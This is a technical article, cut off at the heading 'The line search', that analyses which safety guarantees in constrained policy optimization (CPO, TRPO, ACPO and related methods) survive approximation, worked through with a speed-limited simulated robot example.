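# Which safety guarantees survive first-order and clipped approximations in constrained policy optimization

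## Constrained reinforcement learning and the kinds of guarantee in question

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, for something the designers want to keep low, such as heat, collisions or speed. The agent must then earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost under a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or hurt people nearby while still learning its job. The paper also introduces an algorithm, CPO, and proves that if each training step solves a certain optimization problem exactly, the cost can exceed its limit by no more than a known amount.

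Solving that problem exactly is impractical for a large neural network. CPO itself uses approximations, and many later algorithms replace the problem with one that takes less computation to solve. How much of the proof still applies depends on the replacement and on what "guarantee" means, since safety claims in this literature come in at least five strengths.

### A robot with a speed limit

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trained simulated robots to walk under a speed limit. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, and the limit was half the speed an unconstrained robot reached after training on a million samples. Reward and cost conflict because the robot earns more reward by covering more ground, which it does by moving faster. To keep the numbers simple, we can divide one robot's speed by its top speed, so that the cost of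 each step ranges from 0 (standing still) to 1 (top speed).

The robot's policy $\pi(a|s)$ is its rule of behaviour: the probability of each action $a$ (a set of motor commands) in each state $s$ (its joint positions and velocities). The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later steps counting for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

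The cost return $J_C(\pi)$ is the same sum with the cost in place of the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximizing $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le b$, where $b$ is the cost limit. Some papers write $d$ for the limit. A CMDP may also have several costs, each with its own limit.

With the discount $\gamma$ at 0.99, the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to 100, so the robot's cost return cannot exceed 100, and a limit of 25 lets it average a quarter of its top speed. This average depends mostly on the early steps, because the first 69 carry half of the total weight. A robot that runs at top speed through the second half of a 1,000-step episode adds only about 0.65 to its discounted cost. Anyone who cares about late steps as much as early ones has to account for this when choosing the discount and the limit.

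### Advantages and critics

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the robot first takes action $a$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi$ is defined the same way for cost. If leaning forward in mid-stride has a cost advantage of 0.3, then doing so once and following the policy afterwards raises the expected discounted cost from that state by 0.3.

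Averaged over the policy's own actions, the advantage in any state is zero. Averaged over the actions of a new policy $\pi'$ it generally differs from zero, and the theory uses the largest such average as a yardstick, the worst-state cost advantage:

$$\epsilon_C=\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)]\big|$$

Nobody knows the true values for a robot of any complexity. A neural network called the critic estimates them from experience, and a second critic does so for cost. Write $\hat V_C$ for the cost critic's estimate and $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$. The critic's one-step error is $e_t=c_t+\gamma\hat V_C(s_{t+1})-\hat V_C(s_t)$, the cost that came in plus the estimate for the next state, minus the estimate a step earlier. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends these errors over many steps:

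$$\hat A_{C,t}=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda_{\text{GAE}})^l\,e_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=0$, the estimate relies on the critic after a single step. At $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=1$, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the costs the robot incurred minus the critic's starting estimate. This is noisier but less sensitive to errors in the critic. Zhang and colleagues used 0.95 for both reward and cost.

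### Judging a policy that has not yet run

Each update replaces the current policy $\pi$ with a new one, $\pi'$. The direct way to learn whether $\pi'$ respects the speed limit is to run it, which on a physical robot is the very risk in question. It is also slow, since the optimizer compares many candidates within one update and each would need fresh episodes. So the algorithm has to judge $\pi'$ on data that $\pi$ collected. An exact formula for the change in cost does exist:

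$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\,|\,\pi')$ is the state distribution, the discounted share of time the robot spends in each state. The states and actions in this formula both come from the new policy, and the old data contain neither.

The actions are easy to correct. The probability ratio $r(s,a)=\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$ reweights them: if the old policy leaned forward with probability 0.10 and the new one does so with probability 0.13, each recorded lean counts 1.3 times. The states are much harder, because the chance of reaching a state depends on every action before it, and the correction is a product of all the earlier ratios. A ratio of 1.05 over 100 steps already multiplies to 131. The surrogate therefore corrects the actions and leaves the states alone:

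$$J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The surrogate for reward has the same form. It does not account for how a new policy changes the states visited. For example, if a robot leans forward more often, it reaches higher speeds, where there is little data because the old policy seldom reached them. The surrogate matches the true return to first order for a tiny change of policy, but it can be very inaccurate for a larger one.

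The field uses two measures of how small a policy change is. Total variation (TV), $\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)|$, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of actions, and is at most 1. The KL divergence, $\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$, is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new action probability to the old one. It is infinite if the new policy uses an action that the old one never took. Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The trust region of radius $\delta$ is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most $\delta$. If $\delta=0.01$, the average TV is at most 0.071.

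The same step can satisfy a limit on KL divergence and exceed a limit on the ratio. Suppose the robot has only two actions, lean or don't, and the chance of leaning goes from 0.10 to 0.13. The KL divergence is about 0.005, which is within a radius of 0.01. The ratio for leaning is 1.3, which is outside the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. Beyond that range, further changes in the ratio don't affect a clipped objective.

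The surrogate only estimates cost, so the algorithm also needs a way to limit it. CPO imposes the limit as a constraint on every update. A common alternative is to penalize cost using a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$. The agent maximizes $J(\pi)-\nu\,(J_C(\pi)-b)$, and after each batch of data the algorithm resets $\nu$ to $\max\big(0,\ \nu+\alpha(J_C(\pi)-b)\big)$. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a cost return of 35 against a limit of 25, $\nu$ rises by 0.1 per update, and it keeps rising until the cost return is back under 25. The weakness of this method is that $\nu$ lags behind changes in cost. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot this way, and it kept roughly to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than $\nu$ could adjust.

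From here on, the speed-limited robot example uses a discount of 0.99, a cost per step between 0 and 1, a cost limit of 25, a KL radius of 0.01, a clip range of 0.2 and a worst-state cost advantage of 0.05. The discount, radius and clip range match settings in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The cost limit and cost advantage are round figures for illustration.

### Five strengths of claim

| Kind of claim | What it would mean for the robot | Who can work with it |
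|---|---|---|
| Per update | After every single update, the new policy's cost return is at most 25 plus a known margin. | Someone who trains on the physical robot, where each intermediate policy drives real motors |
| With high probability | With probability at least 95%, no policy in the whole training run has a cost return above 25. | The same person, once finite data and an imperfect model come into the account |
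| On average | The mean cost return of the first 1,000 policies is at most 25 plus a small margin, though one of them may reach 60. | Someone who pays for the total, such as wear on the joints |
| Asymptotic | If training went on forever, the cost return would settle at 25 or below. | Someone who trains in simulation and installs only the final policy |
| Heuristic | In ten test runs the cost return ended near 25, and no theorem covers the eleventh. | Someone who can measure the finished policy before anyone depends on it |

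The first two kinds of guarantee overlap. Trust-region theorems assume that the current cost return, the advantages and the KL divergence are known exactly, but a real algorithm estimates all of them from a batch of episodes. An accurate claim about a single update in practice therefore usually holds only with some probability.

Such claims can be proved under additional assumptions. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved that, with a probability the user can set close to 1, every policy their algorithm runs during training keeps its expected cost under the limit. The algorithm draws many plausible models of the robot's physics and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in all of them. The proof requires Gaussian noise, a prior model whose error has a known bound, and at least one starting policy that is safe under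 every physics the prior allows. They note that no policy can be certified safe without such prior knowledge. They also tested a version on a remote-controlled race car, and it stayed safe throughout training over three random seeds. That result is good heuristic evidence, but the proof doesn't cover it because this version used neural networks in place of Gaussian-process models.

A guarantee that holds on average allows individual policies to violate the constraint. For example, policies with costs of 35 and 15 meet a threshold of 25 on average, although the first exceeds it. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) includes an experiment in which a standard multiplier method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint. An asymptotic guarantee holds only in the limit, but training stops at a finite step, and the theorem may not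 indicate how far that step is from the limit.

Neither gap need matter much when training in simulation. The simulated robot can break the speed limit a thousand times without doing any harm, and the final policy can be measured directly. Discounted cost lies between 0 and 100, so by Hoeffding's inequality 738 fresh episodes are enough to estimate the cost return to within 5 units with 95% confidence. A simulator can run these in an afternoon, though the estimate is only useful if the simulator resembles the real machine. On hardware, the same test would mean running 738 episodes under a policy that might be unsafe. The problem is harder still for a planetary rover, which *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) takes as its main example of a learner that must be safe at every step. A safe location is useful to the rover only if it can also get there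 and leave again by a safe path.

Authors do not always agree on which kind of guarantee an algorithm supports. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as guaranteeing near-satisfaction of the constraints at each iteration. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorted several dozen algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training, after convergence, or neither. It put CPO under neither, along with FOCOPS, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, and PPO-Lagrangian, which pairs a clipped objective with a multiplier. The classification of CPO is reasonable because its theorem lets the cost exceed the limit by a margin and covers the exact update, which the code only approximates. The classification of PPO-Lagrangian is not disputed, and Zhang and colleagues called it an open question whether that algorithm has any worst-case guarantee.

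### What a limit on an expectation leaves open

Every constraint so far limits an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some very bad episodes. A robot that walks at a quarter of top speed in every episode has an expected cost return of 25, as does one that stands still in three-quarters of episodes and sprints at top speed in the rest. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that if the expected cost return is at most 25, at most half of all episodes can have a cost return of 50 or more, and at most a quarter can reach the maximum of 100. A stronger guarantee that the constraint holds would not tighten these bounds.

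Wachi and colleagues describe stricter constraints, which must hold with probability 1 for either the total cost of each episode or the cost of each step. They observe that the extra safety usually reduces reward. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions a milder option, which replaces the expected cost with a risk measure such as CVaR, the average cost over the worst few percent of episodes.

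A limit on expected cost can also bound the probability of entering a forbidden state. Suppose each step has a cost of 1 when the robot is in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The probability of ever entering a forbidden state is then at most the expected number of visits, so limiting that number to 0.01 keeps the probability at 1% or less. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability can't exceed 1.

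Discounting breaks this technique for long episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a correction that restores it exactly, but for 1,000-step episodes at a discount of 0.99, the correction makes the allowance per step about 2,300 times smaller. The allowance shrinks because discounting gives later steps less weight. A forbidden state on the last step has a weight of roughly 0.00004, and the limit must be tight enough to exclude even that.

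## The trust-region bounds on reward and cost

CPO evaluates a new policy by its surrogate cost, and its safety guarantee bounds how far that surrogate can be from the true cost. The derivation starts from an exact identity and loses some accuracy at each step.

### From an exact identity to a bound

The identity is the formula for the change in cost from the previous section, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Given a state and an action, the cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $c_t+\gamma V_C^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_C^\pi(s_t)$, where $V_C^\pi$ is the old policy's true cost value. Now run the new policy $\pi'$ and add these terms up with weights $\gamma^t$. Every value after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves the new policy's costs minus the old policy's value at the start:

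$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tA_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)$$

Grouping the sum by state turns the left side into $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\bar a(s)$, where $\bar a(s)$ is the mean cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$. The surrogate puts $d^\pi$ in place of $d^{\pi'}$. Since $|\bar a(s)|$ is at most $\epsilon_C$ in every state, the error from this swap is at most

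$$\frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big|$$

It remains to limit how far the state distribution can move. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of going from one state to another under $\pi$. Achiam and colleagues show that

$$d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}(P_{\pi'}-P_{\pi})\,d^{\pi}$$

The product $(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi)d^\pi$ is the difference that one step of the new policy makes, starting from states the robot normally visits. Its total size is at most twice the average TV between the two policies. The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P_{\pi'}+\gamma^2P_{\pi'}^2+\dots$ and carries this one-step difference through all later steps. A transition matrix cannot enlarge a total difference, so the inverse multiplies it by at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Putting the pieces together gives their Corollary 2:

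$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(s)\big]$$

Corollary 1 gives the corresponding bound for reward. The new return is at least the surrogate minus the same margin, with the reward's worst-state advantage $\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_C$. Corollary 3 replaces TV with KL. By Pinsker's inequality, and because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, the average TV is at most $\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the old policy's states. A more general version of the theorem allows any function in place of the true value, which matters when a critic supplies the estimates.

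To see where the margin comes from, suppose the robot's arena has a gate that the old policy never uses. Under the new policy, the robot walks through it with probability 0.001 per step and never returns, and beyond the gate it moves 0.05 faster than it would under the old policy. The surrogate shows no change in cost because the data contain no states beyond the gate. But the robot spends 9% of its discounted time there, and its cost return rises by 0.45. The bound allows for a rise of 0.99, about twice that. If the robot instead uses the gate with probability 0.03 per step, it spends 75% of its discounted time beyond the gate and the cost return rises by 3.7, while the bound allows for 29.7. The share of time cannot exceed 1, but the margin keeps growing in proportion to TV. The bound is therefore fairly accurate for very small policy changes and far too pessimistic for larger ones.

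### Trust Region Policy Optimization

The forerunner of these results is a bound on reward that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved for any two policies. Kakade and Langford had covered only mixtures of the old policy with a greedy one. With $M$ as the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, the bound is

$$J(\pi')\ge \text{surrogate}-\frac{4\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\max_s\mathrm{TV}(s)\Big)^2$$

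This follows from Corollary 1. The average TV is at most the maximum, and the worst-state advantage is at most $2M$ times the maximum TV, because the old policy's own advantages average to zero.

Schulman and colleagues then replaced the squared TV with the maximum KL divergence and proposed maximizing the surrogate minus this penalty. The penalized objective never exceeds the true return and equals it at the current policy. Any policy that raises the objective therefore raises the true return by at least as much, so the return never falls from one update to the next.

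The difficulty is the size of the penalty. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=1$, its coefficient is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 subtracts 396 from a return that can't exceed 100 if each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Schulman and colleagues noted that this penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces it with a fixed limit on KL divergence. The limit applies to the average divergence over visited states rather than the maximum over all states, which they called a heuristic approximation.

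The theorem behind TRPO didn't cover the practical algorithm, which limits the average divergence between policies rather than the maximum. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) partly addressed this with a bound that penalizes average divergence, which made it possible to state a worst-case change in reward for each TRPO iteration. Achiam and colleagues extended the approach to costs.

### CPO's two updates

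Achiam and colleagues describe two updates with different guarantees, and it is easy to credit one with the properties of the other. The divergence-penalized update is

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}[A^\pi]-\alpha\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C^\pi]}{1-\gamma}+\beta\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}\le b$$

where the expectations use the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. The corollaries supply the coefficients: $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and $\beta=\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$. Because the constraint applies to an upper bound on the true cost, every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the real limit. Keeping the current policy is always an option, so reward never falls. If the starting policy is feasible (meets the limit), so is every later one.

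For the speed-limited robot, $\beta$ is 700. If its cost return is 20 and an update leaves the surrogate cost unchanged, the 5 units remaining below the cost limit allow a KL divergence of about 0.00005, roughly 1/200 of the usual radius.

The update may leave the policy unchanged. Suppose $\alpha$ uses one fixed value of $\epsilon$ for all candidates. A change with average TV $\tau$ raises the surrogate objective by at most $2M\tau$, while the penalty is at least $198\,\epsilon\tau$. Unless some single action has an advantage of more than $99\,\epsilon$, every change scores worse than no change, and the guarantee holds only because the policy stays the same. TRPO's penalty avoids this because it is proportional to KL itself, which shrinks faster than the gain as steps get smaller. Recomputing $\epsilon$ for each candidate would also avoid it, but that requires searching all states each time.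 Achiam and colleagues say only that the steps might be small.

The algorithm that people know as CPO is based on the trust-region update:

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}[A^\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C^\pi]}{1-\gamma}\le b,\qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}\le\delta$$

Here the cost constraint has no safety margin. Propositions 1 and 2 bound what can go wrong:

$$J(\pi')\ge J(\pi)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad J_C(\pi')\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

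If the current policy is feasible, keeping it would give a surrogate gain of zero, so the policy the optimizer chooses has a surrogate gain of at least zero. The constraint limits that policy's surrogate cost to at most $b$. The proofs then use Corollaries 1 to 3 to add the margin for a KL divergence of $\delta$.

The trust-region update can reduce reward and exceed the cost limit, even with an exact solution and perfect estimates. The claim that CPO improves reward monotonically while satisfying the constraints applies only to the penalized update.

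### How large the permitted excess is

With the robot's figures, the excess in Proposition 2 is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\times0.01}\times0.99\times0.05}{(1-0.99)^2}\approx70$$

The bound therefore allows a cost return of up to 95 when the limit is 25 and the largest possible value is 100. A robot that ran at 95% of top speed throughout would satisfy it.

Shrinking the trust region reduces the excess slowly, because the excess is proportional to the square root of $\delta$. Reducing it to 2.5, a tenth of the limit, requires a radius of about $1.3\times10^{-5}$, nearly 800 times smaller than the usual one. The discount matters more. At $\gamma=0.9$ and a radius of 0.01, the excess is 0.64 on a scale whose maximum is 10. Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 and a radius of 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the excess about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. For costs between 0 and 1, a worst-state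 cost advantage of 0.04 would give an excess of 225, although the cost return could not exceed 200.

In the robot's case, the identity alone gives a better bound than the trust-region theory. If the mean cost advantage is at most 0.05 in every state, its average over the new policy's states is also at most 0.05, and the cost return can rise by at most $0.05/0.01=5$. A policy that starts at 25 ends at 30 or below, whatever its KL divergence. The trust-region margin is smaller than 5 only when $\delta$ is below about $5\times10^{-5}$, so at the usual radius this bound comes entirely from the assumption about $\epsilon_C$.

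That assumption is strong. If $\epsilon_C$ were 0.75, the identity would allow a cost return of 100 and give no information either. A small trust region doesn't keep $\epsilon_C$ small, because it limits only the average KL divergence across states. A state that takes up 0.1% of the robot's discounted time can have a KL divergence of 10 and add only 0.01 to the average. The policy can change completely in such a state, and $\epsilon_C$ depends on the worst state, however rarely the robot reaches it. The propositions also use the new policy's $\epsilon_C$, which is unknown before the update.

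### Why the guarantees do not chain

The bounds on individual updates do not add up to a bound on the whole of training, and the reward bound is the first to fail. Its proof requires the current policy to be feasible, but a trust-region update can make it infeasible. Suppose an update leaves the robot with a cost return of 27, which is above the limit. The next update cannot keep this policy, because its surrogate cost is also 27. The optimizer has to choose a policy with a lower surrogate cost, and every such policy may have a negative surrogate gain in reward. In that case, Proposition 1 does not limit the loss in reward.

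Proposition 2 is a little more robust because it still applies to an infeasible current policy if the trust region contains a policy with a surrogate cost of 25 or less. With the robot's figures, if no candidate has a worst-state cost advantage above 0.05, one update can lower the surrogate cost by at most 5, so the problem has no solution when the current cost return is above 30.

In this case, Achiam and colleagues use a recovery step that ignores reward and lowers the surrogate cost as far as the trust region allows. Neither proposition covers the resulting policy. Even when all policies are feasible, the permitted reward losses add up, so the total after ten updates can be ten times the bound for one.

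CPO's guarantee for each update depends on the policy the previous update produced. The penalized update avoids this problem because it never turns a feasible policy into an infeasible one.

### Checking an update after the fact

The propositions apply only to exact solutions of CPO's update, but the corollaries hold for any pair of policies. They contain no optimizer, so it makes no difference whether the new policy came from CPO, a clipped objective or a hand-written rule. Anyone can finish an update by whatever method they like, measure its surrogate cost and its divergence from the old policy, and insert both into the bound:

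$$J_C(\pi')\le\text{surrogate cost}+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times\text{average TV}$$

For the robot, the factor in front of the average TV is 990. An update that ends with a surrogate cost of 22 and an average TV of 0.002 has a cost return of at most 24, which is under the limit. If the bound is over the limit, the user can discard the new policy and keep the old one, though this wastes some computation.

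Measuring TV directly is better than inferring it from KL. If the earlier change in leaning, from 0.10 to 0.13, happens in every state, TV is 0.03 and the margin is 29.7, whereas going through KL and Pinsker's inequality gives about 47. The existing batch is enough to measure TV, since the average TV is half the mean of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's actions, provided that the old policy gives some probability to every action the new one uses.

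A batch gives estimates of the surrogate cost and the average TV, with sampling error, but it can't reliably give $\epsilon_C$ because it may not include the worst state. Without knowledge of the task, the only safe value for the robot is 100, the full range of the cost return. A margin of 2 would then require an average TV of about one in a million. The check is a real guarantee only if one can justify a much smaller $\epsilon_C$, for example from the robot's physics. If $\epsilon_C$ is taken from the largest advantage in the batch, the check is a useful warning signal.

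### A condition that needs no trust region

The identity also gives a way to meet the limit exactly. Suppose that in every state

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big]\le(1-\gamma)\big(b-J_C(\pi)\big)$$

An average over the new policy's states can't exceed the largest value in any of them. Substituting into the identity gives

$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma)\big(b-J_C(\pi)\big)=b$$

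The condition prevents excess cost without limiting KL or TV divergence. It works regardless of which states the new policy visits because it holds in every state. Schulman and colleagues made the corresponding point for reward, that the return cannot fall if the expected advantage is nonnegative in every state.

If the robot's cost return is 20, the condition allows a mean cost advantage of up to 0.05 in each state. At 25 it allows none, and at 30 it requires a reduction of at least 0.05 in every state. The condition doesn't otherwise limit how much the policy can change. The policy could replace every arm movement with a different one, giving a TV of 1, as long as the new movements didn't make the robot faster in the long run.

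This condition is hard to verify because it requires the mean cost advantage in every state that the new policy might reach, and data seldom cover all of those states. Schulman and colleagues considered it typically unavoidable that some states would fail the reward version of the condition when advantages are estimated and policies are approximate. A trust region relies instead on averages that can be estimated from data, but it requires a large margin, which the state-by-state condition does not.

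### What later work does with the horizon factor

Most of the excess comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. One power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing costs over time, and the other from assuming that a deviation can affect every later state.

Both powers remain in a recent extension by Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's cost return exceeds a threshold, a stricter aim than a limit on the mean. Cantelli's inequality bounds that probability using only the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost return. For a threshold $\ell$ and a permitted probability $p$, it is enough that $\mu\le\ell$ and

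$$B=\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\sigma^2-(\ell-\mu)^2\le0$$

If the robot may exceed 25 in at most 5% of episodes and its mean is 20, the standard deviation has to be 1.15 or less.

For the mean, the worst case is the same as in CPO. The bound on $B$ multiplies a longer expression by the same factor, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 1,400 for the robot. Even without the variance term, the bound allows $B$ to exceed 73,000. For cost returns between 0 and 100, $B$ is at most 47,500, so the bound rules out no possible value. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the bound loosens as the discount approaches 1, leaves out estimation error, and covers only the normal update. When the update problem has no solution, Canary switches to one of two recovery steps, and the bound applies to neither.

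Measuring how quickly the effect of a deviation fades can shrink the factor. The CPO proof allows the effect to last forever, but a robot that takes one unusual step will often be back in its normal gait a few steps later. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, replace one power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with an ergodicity coefficient, which is small when the starting state soon stops affecting later states. They prove that no smaller constant works in general for this kind of comparison between state distributions. Their theorem concerns reward, but the same proof works for cost.

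In a system with two states, the coefficient is $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the second eigenvalue of the new policy's transition matrix. When $\lambda$ is near 1, the system forgets its starting state slowly. With $\lambda=0.8$ the coefficient is 4.8 instead of 100, and the robot's excess would fall from 70 to 3.4. The result is harder to use for large systems, because the simplest upper bound on the coefficient grows with the number of states and the coefficient depends on a policy that has not yet run.

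The same idea is essential when there is no discounting and the constraint applies to the long-run average cost per step. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) shows that the TRPO and CPO bounds, rescaled to a per-step average, go to minus infinity as the discount approaches 1, so they guarantee nothing in this setting. The paper replaces them with a bound whose multiplier is the largest value of Kemeny's constant over all policies, minus 1. Kemeny's constant is the average number of steps a policy needs to reach a state drawn at random from its long-run distribution.

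Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, carry this over to constrained problems. Their algorithm has the same form as CPO, with average costs and average advantages. If the current policy is feasible, they claim that the average cost of the next one is at most

$$b+\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sigma\,\epsilon_C$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest value of $(1-\lambda_i)^{-1/2}$ over the eigenvalues of the new policy's transition matrix other than 1. There is no horizon factor left. They describe their constant as tighter than Kemeny's and easier to compute.

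A small example contradicts the lemma behind this claim. Take two states and two actions, where one action leaves the current state with probability 0.005 and the other with probability 0.995. The old policy sometimes uses the second action in one of the states, and the new policy never uses it. The lemma bounds the change in the long-run state distribution by the average TV between the policies times the largest $\sigma$ of any policy, which is 10 here. The distribution moves by 99 times the average TV. The constant of Zhang and Ross is 100 in this example, so their bound holds.

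For a robot with a limit of 0.25 per step and an average-cost $\epsilon_C$ of 0.05, a constant of 10 permits an excess of 0.07, and a constant of 100 permits 0.71. In the second case the cost could reach 0.96 out of a possible 1, which is about as weak a guarantee as CPO's. An average-cost bound is strong only for systems whose starting state soon stops affecting their behavior, and the constant must reflect how soon that happens.

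ACPO's theorem also addresses the chaining problem. When the current policy is over the cost limit, Agnihotri and colleagues replace $\delta$ with $\delta+V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the square of the largest current violation, so the margin grows with that violation. However, the supporting lemma multiplies this square by a factor that depends on the cost gradient, and the theorem omits that factor. The proof of the reward bound also treats the current policy as feasible because its divergence from itself is zero, even though a policy over the limit violates the cost constraint. The reward guarantee after a violation is therefore no better established for ACPO than for CPO.

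## What the second-order solver already approximates

Propositions 1 and 2 apply to a policy that solves CPO's trust-region problem exactly. CPO's code solves a simpler problem, tests the result on the sampled data, and switches to a separate rule when the simpler problem has no solution.

### The simplified problem

The policy is a neural network, so an update is a change $x$ in the network's weights. Achiam and colleagues approximate the reward and cost surrogates by straight lines around the current weights. They approximate the KL divergence by a quadratic, because both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the current policy. Let $g$ and $g_C$ be the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, known as the Fisher information matrix. The update then solves

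$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+g_C^\top x\le b,\qquad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta$$

Each of the solver's approximations can produce an update that violates a different premise. Proposition 1 requires the surrogate gain in reward to be at least zero, but a positive linear estimate doesn't ensure that. Proposition 2 requires the surrogate cost to be at most $b$, but the linear cost constraint enforces this only approximately. Both propositions require the KL divergence to be at most $\delta$, but the quadratic approximation can underestimate it.

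The leaning robot example shows the size of these errors. Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of leaning in every state, the robot leans with probability 0.10, and leaning has a cost advantage of 0.3. Leaning also earns reward, so the solver takes the largest step it can. If the cost return starts at 23.5, the linear formula predicts a surrogate cost of 24.9, which is under the limit. The probability of leaning actually rises to 0.151, which gives a surrogate cost of 25.2 and a KL divergence of 0.0128 instead of 0.01, so the step breaks both constraints. Halving the step reduces the cost error from 0.29 to 0.07, since the largest omitted term grows with the square of the step.

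The simplified problem has a solution of the form

$$x=\frac1\eta H^{-1}(g-\nu g_C)$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step and $\nu$ is the price on cost. Achiam and colleagues derive both numbers from the dual problem, which has one unknown for the trust region and one for each cost. For a single cost they give a closed formula. If the best step for reward stays under the cost limit, $\nu$ is zero and the step is the same as TRPO's. If the robot is exactly at the limit and the best step for reward would raise the cost, $\nu$ removes just enough of the cost gradient to keep the linear estimate of cost constant. CPO computes $\nu$ afresh at each update, so it doesn't lag behind the cost as a learned multiplier does. The dual formula is exact for the simplified problem, provided that $H$ is positive definite, and adds no error beyond those in its inputs.

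Inverting $H$ takes the most computation. The network for the four-legged robot in the CPO experiments has about 4,500 weights, so $H$ has about 20 million entries. CPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies $H$ by a vector without ever building the matrix. *LOCU* (2026), an algorithm for problems with several cost functions, needs one such calculation for the reward and one for each cost, and these take up most of its computing time.

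Stopping the conjugate gradient method early makes the step's direction and length slightly wrong, so the new policy does not exactly maximize the objective. This matters little for the bounds, which hold for any policy that meets their premises, even if it is not optimal.

### The line search

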